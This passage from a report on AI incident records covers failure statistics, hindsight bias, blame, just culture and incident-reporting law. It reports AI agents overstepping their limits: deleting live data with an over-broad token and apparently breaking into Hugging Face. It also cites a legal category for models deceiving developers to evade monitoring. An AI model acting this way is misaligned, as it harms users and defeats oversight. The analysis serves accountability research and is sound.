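Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied software developers' own records instead of news stories. They collected 13,602 problem reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects and analysed a random sample of 385 faults. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0 per cent) and changes in software that a project depended on (21.9 per cent). These labels are better supported than most in the AIID, because developers had often recorded the change that fixed the fault.

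With 385 cases, the margin of error for any share is at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 385), or about 5 percentage points. But that margin applies only to the population sampled, which was popular projects written in Python. Only 37 of the faults came from finished applications, and most of the rest came from the frameworks and libraries that developers use to build agents. Shah and colleagues also looked for causes and symptoms that tend to occur together, but do not treat these associations as proof of causation.

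The two studies rank agent failures so differently because journalists write about agents that exceed their instructions, while developers file reports about mismatched data formats. Neither ranking shows which failures are most common among agents in general.

### Who responds after harm

Richards and colleagues studied accountability by analysing the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged responses from the organisations that developed or deployed the system involved, hoping to learn more about what went wrong. The tag appeared on 163 reports about 48 incidents, but only five of these reports were official statements that an organisation issued on its own initiative. Even those included little about what the organisation had learned or would change.

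Many of the other tagged reports contained comments obtained by journalists or regulators, which often shifted the blame. When a hospital found that software for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it.

Incidents were more likely to have a tagged response when the developer and deployer were both unknown than when one known organisation had filled both roles. Incidents with both unknown made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses, while those with one organisation in both roles made up 45 per cent of the database but only 33 per cent of the incidents with tagged responses.

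Most of the anonymous cases involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from victims, communities and legislators demanding action, so they are not evidence that anonymous developers are more accountable. It is plausible that the public reacts strongly when there is nobody to answer for an incident, but 29 per cent of 48 is only about 14 incidents.

Richards and colleagues also suggest, on evidence they call tentative, that organisations get better responses to failures than individual users do. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. In some Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, journalists blamed the company rather than the driver, contrary to the pattern Elish described.

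### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The best-known statistic from these databases is the yearly total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025, which shows how much a total depends on how incidents are collected. Totals for past years also change as editors add older cases.

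As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain, a raw count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

If the AIID recorded the same share of incidents in 2024 and 2025, the number of incidents per unit of use fell by about 22 per cent if use doubled, but rose by about 24 per cent if use grew by a quarter. The AIID does not measure use, so its totals are compatible with either. The AI Index also reports a survey in which the share of businesses that had experienced an AI incident was 8 per cent in both years. Among businesses that had experienced incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

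The choice of what to count can matter even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many people at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of individual instances rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

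Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately and comparing how fast each grows. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst should decline to classify the trend. The comparison can still work when reporting is incomplete, as long as the gaps stay about the same from year to year. That consistency is doubtful for cases of self-harm involving chatbots, which have attracted lawsuits and heavy press coverage.

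There is also no agreed rule for counting repeated failures. The AIID lists dozens of Tesla crashes as separate incidents, whereas Kumar and colleagues give each attack campaign a single record, however many victims it had.

### Why a share of records is not a failure rate

A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records in the Agent Incident Registry, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered the consequences. This share depends mainly on how events became public, as the figures for all 487 records show, so it does not mean that a quarter of agent failures cause harm.

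| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as a demonstration of what an attacker could do because no customer is known to have suffered harm. As researchers publish more such flaws, the share of records that involve realised harm falls, even if agents are no safer. Excluding the records from one prolific security website raises that share from 24 to 31 per cent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

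The same problem distorts comparisons between types of agent, so these records cannot show whether autonomy increases the risk of harm. Harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records for assistants and 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 assistant records were disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. Among failures with no attacker, harm occurred in all four assistant cases and in 13 of the 16 autonomous ones.

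Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry contains.

### Failures that never enter a database

The AIID draws mainly on English-language media, and news coverage favours surprising or controversial events. The interests of individual contributors also affect which incidents it includes. Seven of its incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection product, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the efforts of a small team of editors.

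Gradual or scattered harm is even less likely to appear in incident databases. The customer whom the bank's model wrongly refused a loan would see only an ordinary refusal and have nothing to report to a journalist. The Agent Incident Registry would exclude her case anyway, because it does not cover systems that only score applicants.

Companies can also overlook their own incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. They add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are poorly placed to observe failures. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

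### What mandatory crash reports add

US regulators have required companies operating automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues class these reports as direct measurement, their strongest category of evidence. A minor crash that meets the legal threshold should enter the record whether or not a journalist hears of it. Each report also comes from the company that holds the vehicle's data, and regulators can penalise false or incomplete reports, as they did with Cruise.

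Analysts can't calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes alone. They also need to know how far each company's cars drove, since ten crashes in a million miles is five times the rate of ten in five million. They need to examine the causes as well, because another vehicle may have hit the automated one, as happened in most of the earlier crashes involving Uber's test cars. Reporting duties that cover only one industry can also make it appear more dangerous than others simply because its failures are on record.

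An incident rate would be harder to calculate for chatbots and agents, even with mandatory reports, because their use has no obvious unit equivalent to a mile. A conversation may last a minute or months, and an agent may take one action or thousands.

### Using the records to improve tests and guide investigations

Incident records can reveal gaps in a test even when they cannot establish how often failures occur. One well-documented case is enough, however rare the failure. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether an attacker can hijack an agent with hidden instructions. Because every test involves an attacker, InjecAgent cannot detect the kind of failure found in the 92 registry records that involve no attacker, such as an agent running a destructive command by mistake.

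The databases would be more useful for this purpose if they recorded more about how people supervised the system. Wang and colleagues point out that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records how independently an agent was working, whether anyone had to approve its actions, or whether those actions could be undone.

Past incidents can also help investigators decide where to start. In the nine-second deletion, the agent used an access token that was intended for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. Someone investigating the hypothetical lost database from earlier would therefore have good reason to check that agent's permissions early. But even if excessive permissions had contributed to most recorded deletions, that would not establish that they contributed to the loss of this database.

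## Studies of hindsight, blame and learning from failure

People who interpret the records of a failure usually know from the start that it ended badly. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge distorts judgement. Other researchers have tested whether separate investigators name the same causes, and whether organisations that analyse their failures have fewer later failures. Much of this evidence comes from medicine and aviation, which have investigated failures for far longer than AI developers.

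### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students learned no outcome. Others read that one of the four had occurred, though this was usually false. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Students who learned no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

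Fischhoff told another group to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but this hardly helped, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated its relevance at 4.28 when they were given no outcome and 5.78 when they were told the British had won. An investigator who reads that OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in May 2026 may likewise think this was an obvious warning. To judge the staff fairly, the investigator would need to know how many other unusual things they saw that month.

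A bias of this size could have a large effect on blame. In the hypothetical storage case, the team that loosened a check had a degree of blame of 0.05, because it saw only a 10 per cent chance that the other two checks would both fail. In Fischhoff's experiment, learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. An investigator with the same bias would think the team should have seen an 18 per cent chance, and would put its degree of blame at 0.09.

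The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all their comparisons. They used emotionally neutral events, so their result may not apply to inquiries into serious harm.

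Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision by its result even though they know the risks at the time it was made. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

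The finding that outcomes affect how people judge decisions has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when it succeeded than when it failed, and the difference was still 0.64 among those who said that outcomes should not count.

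Professionals are also susceptible to outcome bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 anaesthetists review 21 cases, each in two versions that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. They found that reviewers were about 30 per cent more likely to judge the same care substandard when the injury was severe.

Judging a decision by its results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. A regulator that cannot see a company's test reports may therefore be right to draw conclusions from the harm. This justification weakens as the company discloses more of its decision record.

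An inquiry could limit both biases by giving some reviewers the decision file before they learn the outcome, mixed in with files on similar decisions that turned out well. A bank examiner could do this with the approval papers for several lending models. It would be much harder after a famous incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because nearly all qualified reviewers would already know the outcome.

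### Whether investigators name the same causes

Separate investigators often disagree about the causes of the same accident. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the loss of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two used STAMP, Leveson's control-based model, and 65 per cent of the causes they identified overlapped. The other two used AcciMap, which arranges causes on levels from equipment up to government, and their overlap was 38 per cent. The overlap between analyses that used different methods was as low as 8 per cent.

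*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a more controlled test, in which 30 safety practitioners analysed the Uber crash in Tempe twice, four weeks apart. The researchers supplied the contributing factors, so the practitioners only had to organise them. With AcciMap, the practitioners usually put a factor on the same level both times (76 per cent), but only 36 per cent of the causal links they drew in the second session matched links they had drawn in the first. When the researchers compared ten experienced practitioners with one another, the typical match was 57 per cent for levels and 27 per cent for links. The researchers considered 80 per cent acceptable.

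Agreement was lowest on the links, which show which factor led to which and so matter most for causal attribution. The study may exaggerate the problem, because the practitioners had little training in the methods and worked alone for an hour on each analysis, whereas a real team deliberates for months. But it may also understate the problem, because nobody had to discover the facts, which is another source of disagreement in real inquiries.

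Analysts agreed more when they used a method based on STAMP, perhaps because it gives them a ready-made diagram of who controls whom. But two analysts who start from the same diagram can make the same mistake. A bulletin from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, calls this danger "What You Look For Is What You Find". Branford concluded in a thesis on AcciMap that better procedures could remove some differences between analysts, but that others were arguably unavoidable because they came from judgement.

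People agree more about broad questions, as they did when labelling the failures of AI agents. In *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, agreement was 0.45 on how many root causes an event had and 0.70 on the general category of a cause, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports that 42 anaesthetists who reviewed 48 mishaps agreed well beyond chance on whether the care was appropriate and whether anyone had made an error. However, Caplan and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers can agree because the same outcome has influenced them all.

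A forum that can obtain two independent analyses should give most weight to the causes that appear in both. A combined list of causes would include the false findings of both teams.

### Dividing blame between people and machines

Juries and the public also have to divide blame between people and machines. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; final version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver, either of which could be human or machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a human and a machine about equally (53 and 50 points out of 100).

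When the human and machine drivers both failed to act, participants blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points in one study and 13 in another. The presence of a person seemed to reduce the blame placed on the machine. A machine as main driver received 68 points of blame when the standby was also a machine, but 57 for the same error when the standby was human. Participants thought the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain why it was blamed less. The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and five.

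The Tempe crash also involved both machine and human error, since the software failed to brake in time and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient on the makers of automated cars, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, who held a person more responsible for a shared mistake when the person's partner was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when participants imagined themselves as that person. The researchers think this is because observers see an AI as more constrained, and so as a less plausible moral agent.

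The result reverses when the error is clearly the AI's. In a small experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user set a harmless goal and the AI chose a harmful way to reach it. Participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45, which is still high for someone who had asked for nothing harmful. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) similarly criticised users for giving unclear instructions or not switching to another model, though some blamed the developer.

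No court can make an AI system pay, so it matters who gets the blame people would otherwise assign to it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. At first, participants could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself, and 36 per cent assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

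Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide for a precise estimate, and the participants answered alone online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. But even a small shift can be costly to a victim, because some American states deny all compensation to anyone partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, so people do not always excuse machines.

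### Whether expecting to answer for a decision improves it

The frameworks for trustworthy AI assume that people take more care if they expect to answer for what they do. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that this is true only under fairly specific conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience and don't know what it wants to hear. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, entitled to ask, and interested in accuracy and in how they reached the decision.

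Under other conditions, accountability can make decisions worse. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view. People who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it, as an engineer might after learning of a review only once they had approved a release. Accountability can also lead people to give weight to irrelevant details because they want to show that they considered everything.

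Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less likely to keep investing in a failing choice if they expected to be judged on how they had decided rather than on how the choice turned out. An accountability forum with a strong outcome bias may therefore encourage the defensiveness it later criticises.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability makes people less likely to rely uncritically on an automated aid. Students performed a simulated flying task with an aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had not flagged and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Making students answer for other things, such as their response time, did not have this benefit. A bank that judges loan officers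 on how quickly they clear files should not expect this to help them catch the lending model's mistakes.

Laboratory results may not carry over to experienced staff. In a small 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

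### Learning from accidents in aviation

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from failure. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's crews.

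The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system, removes identifying details from the reports and circulates warnings. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

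Flying has become far safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, put the worldwide risk of death at 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings for 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million for 2018–2022, which is about 39 times lower. Reporting and investigation probably contributed, because engineers and regulators learned from them which dangers to address. But airlines gained more reliable engines, better simulators and collision warnings over the same period. After the TWA crash, regulators also required airliners to carry alarms that warn of approaching ground. The fall in risk therefore cannot show how much the reporting system contributed.

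A before-and-after comparison in one organisation is even less reliable. Organisations tend to start inquiries after an unusually bad period, so their failure rates would probably fall anyway. Serious failures are also rare. Suppose a hospital averages two operations a year on the wrong part of the body, and has only one in the year after an inquiry. If the inquiry had changed nothing, the hospital would still have one or none in about 41 per cent of years. A better test would introduce a remedy at some sites before others and compare them over several years.

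### Weak remedies in hospitals

Hospitals adopted root cause analysis partly to imitate industries like aviation, and the results have been disappointing. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from one American medical centre over eight years. The most common of the 731 proposed solutions were training (20 per cent), process changes (20 per cent) and reinforcing existing policy (15 per cent). Several types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

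The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, grades remedies by strength, as *Improving health system responses when patients are harmed* explains. Strong remedies usually change the system. For example, a hospital can remove a dangerous concentrated drug from its wards so that nobody can pick it up by mistake. Retraining staff is a weak remedy because it relies on everyone remembering the lesson.

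*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* found that a third of recommendations were for staff education or reviews of existing policy. It attributes this partly to investigators often relying on interviews and documents, where individual mistakes are easy to see, and seldom observing people at work. Investigators of AI agents face a similar risk, because a transcript records the agent's error in detail but may contain nothing about the deadline that led a manager to skip a test.

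A systematic review by Jimmy Martín-Delgado and colleagues (2020) found that only 2 of 21 studies could link root cause analysis to safer care. This shows a lack of evidence more than a failure of the method, because few hospitals measure what happens after an inquiry. One of the better results comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which used its analyses of suicides on psychiatric wards to write a checklist for removing physical hazards, such as fixtures that could support a noose. Bradley Watts and colleagues reported in 2012 that suicides fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions after the checklist was introduced. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the remedy was strong and acted directly on the way people had died.

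### Audits and published failures in AI

The best-known evidence that publishing a failure can change an AI product comes from two audits of commercial software that identifies a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that the software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test and added two companies the first audit had not covered.

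| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not audited | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not audited | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of its publication. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos, which that audit did not cover, suggest that the three did not improve merely because the whole industry was improving. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier error rates, and the audited companies knew what kind of test to expect. The audit also had advantages that few others share, since it named the companies and anyone could repeat the measurement through the products' public interfaces.

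New York City has tried to get similar results by law. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

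Enforcement has not resolved this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law created a forum with the power to impose fines, but the department made little use of it.

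Recent evidence on AI incidents consists mostly of developers' promises. After Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt. It began publishing its prompts and promised stricter review of changes and round-the-clock monitoring. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI attributed this to a software update that restored outdated instructions, and said the update had been live for 16 hours. In both cases, xAI failed to stop a harmful change to Grok's instructions before the public saw the results, though the two changes were not identical. The published prompts helped outsiders look for the cause.

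The attack on Hugging Face seems to have affected other companies more quickly. Matias and Zhang noted that these companies soon found similar incidents of their own. It is harder to establish whether the remedies work, because the evidence for OpenAI's new monitoring comes from OpenAI itself.

### Whether an inquiry should assign blame

People who want inquiries to avoid blame argue that those who made a mistake usually know most about it, and will not describe it if they expect punishment. Denmark tested this in 2001 by changing its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes in confidence and without penalty. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it. The figures do not show that accidents became rarer, but inquiries could now learn from near misses that controllers had evidently not been reporting.

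Punishment also does little to prevent unintended slips. An engineer who misreads the name of a database does not choose to take a risk, so a harsher penalty would not prevent the mistake. Blame can also end an inquiry too early, because finding a person at fault seems to explain the whole failure. If the NTSB had examined only Vasquez's phone use, it would not have learned that Uber seldom reviewed the videos of its operators.

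The case for assigning blame starts with failures that involved deliberate choices rather than slips. Cruise's staff knew that the taxi had dragged a woman, and the Post Office continued to prosecute people while defendants were challenging its software. Calling these events system failures would hide what particular people chose to do. Those who suffer harm may also want someone to admit responsibility, which a promise to improve procedures does not provide. Supporters can also cite the experiments in which accountability reduced careless reliance on automation, and the wider argument that the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to take care.

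In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the American physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost agreed that hospitals were right to stop blaming staff for honest errors. But some doctors still did not clean their hands after hospitals had made it easy and explained why it mattered. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for repeated violations of such rules, including short suspensions.

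Their position is close to "just culture", a compromise that James Reason helped to popularise and that European aviation law has adopted. An organisation with a just culture punishes people for gross negligence and deliberate violations, but not for honest mistakes. A common version, from the American engineer and lawyer David Marx, has three categories, which could apply to the lost database as follows.

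| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer mistypes a setting in one of the checks | Support the engineer and make the mistake harder to repeat |
| Risky habit | A team skips the second review because everyone does | Coach the team and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | A manager switches off all the checks, knowing that customers could lose data | Discipline the manager |

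Reason also recommended a substitution test, which means considering whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little.

The compromise depends on somebody being able to tell these categories apart. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written widely on just culture, argues that recklessness is a judgement people make about conduct, so the important question is who makes it. If the managers who set the deadline also classify the engineer's shortcut, they have a reason to call it reckless. Caplan and colleagues' results suggest that outcomes will also influence the classification, so the same skipped review may be classed as a habit if nothing happens and as reckless if a customer suffers a serious loss. Organisations can reduce both problems by having someone outside the chain of command classify the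 conduct, if possible before learning how much harm it caused.

Just culture also deals more with employees than with companies. A regulator could protect an engineer who reports a mistake and still hold the employer to account for understaffing the team. This would keep most of the benefit of candour, and it fits Kroll's view that an organisation can answer for a failure that no individual caused alone. But an employer that expects a penalty has a reason to discourage staff from writing things down, so some proposals for AI would also protect companies that report their own incidents.

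## Rules on records, reporting and investigation

People outside a company can question it about a failure only if they hear of it, and until recently the company mostly decided whether they did. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a law that September, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Under most of these rules, a company must judge early whether its AI led to a harm serious enough to report, but the rules differ widely in what it must establish afterwards.

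### Records of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that rates people's creditworthiness. In the lending example, the vendor that supplied the model would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer. Article 12 requires such a system to log events automatically throughout its life. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control, usually for at least six months. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years and collect data on how the system performs once it is in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

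The Act does not define accountability, but in *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) treats duties like these as the Act's accountability measures. Constantino argues that they work only if the vendor builds a system that people can supervise and the bank supervises it.

The logs could help investigators reconstruct how the model scored the refused applicant, but Article 12 largely does not specify what they must contain. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical records, such as user inputs and changes in permissions, from organisational ones, such as who approved a change and how staff passed on a warning. Automatic logs mostly capture technical records. The documentation required by the Act may preserve some organisational ones, but investigators will often still need emails and interviews to find out what managers knew.

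These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the AI omnibus, and the Commission reports that negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The amendments came into force that summer, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI briefing frontier AI models gone rogue*. They postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The bank's vendor therefore has another year to comply.

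### The causal link in Article 73

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. An event qualifies if the system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not have to be reported. A wrongly refused loan would qualify only if the refusal broke a law protecting fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination.

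The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within at most 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, describes these deadlines as starting once the provider knows of the incident and sees at least a likely link. The Act's text counts them from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a slow investigation should not postpone the report. The difference may be small in practice, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, and a provider that doubts its system was involved can argue that it is not yet aware of one.

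A "reasonable likelihood" is a low standard, and the Act does not express it as a number. It may well be lower than a civil court's "more likely than not" test, which makes sense because an unnecessary report does far less harm than a wrongful verdict. The link between the AI system and the incident can also be indirect. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes draft guidance under which an incident can qualify even if a person made the final decision, as when a doctor relies on a faulty analysis or a bank refuses a loan over a faulty credit assessment.

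Critics object that the draft guidance assumes one system, one failure and a simple chain from cause to effect. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that this leaves out harm that builds up through interactions between AI systems. The attack on Hugging Face, in which some 700 agents took part and exchanged messages, would be hard to describe on a form designed for one malfunction. The Act's wording seems broad enough to include such cases, so the Commission could fix much of the problem by changing the guidance and the form.

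The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the exact version that investigators need for reruns. But the provider only has to give notice, so an authority that wants a copy of the original would have to ask for it quickly.

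The provider also conducts at least the initial investigation. Authorities can demand documents and sometimes source code, but the first explanation of what caused the failure comes from a company whose own decisions may be among the causes. Halpern's work on causal models showed that a decision cannot count as a cause if it is left out of the model.

### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone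 them.

"Without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The code calls for more information about causes than any of the other rules here. A report should describe the chain of events and include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed. The company should update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final version within 60 days after that. It can therefore admit uncertainty at first and correct itself later. The code lists what the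 analysis should cover but not how to do it. Much of Ezell and colleagues' objection to an earlier draft therefore still stands.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incomplete information is one ground for a fine.

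### The American state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, as the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced. It requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

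- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

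New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California. Only the last of the four kinds of incident can apply when no harm has occurred. Developers in California have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the limit in New York and Illinois as 72 hours.

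These reports need to contain very little about causes. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe the required contents as little more than the date and a brief summary. In California, the developer must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but not what caused it.

| Rules | Trigger | Near misses | Deadline | Causal content | Independent inquiry |
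|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | No | 2, 10 or 15 days | Likely link to the system, then an investigation by the provider | Not required |
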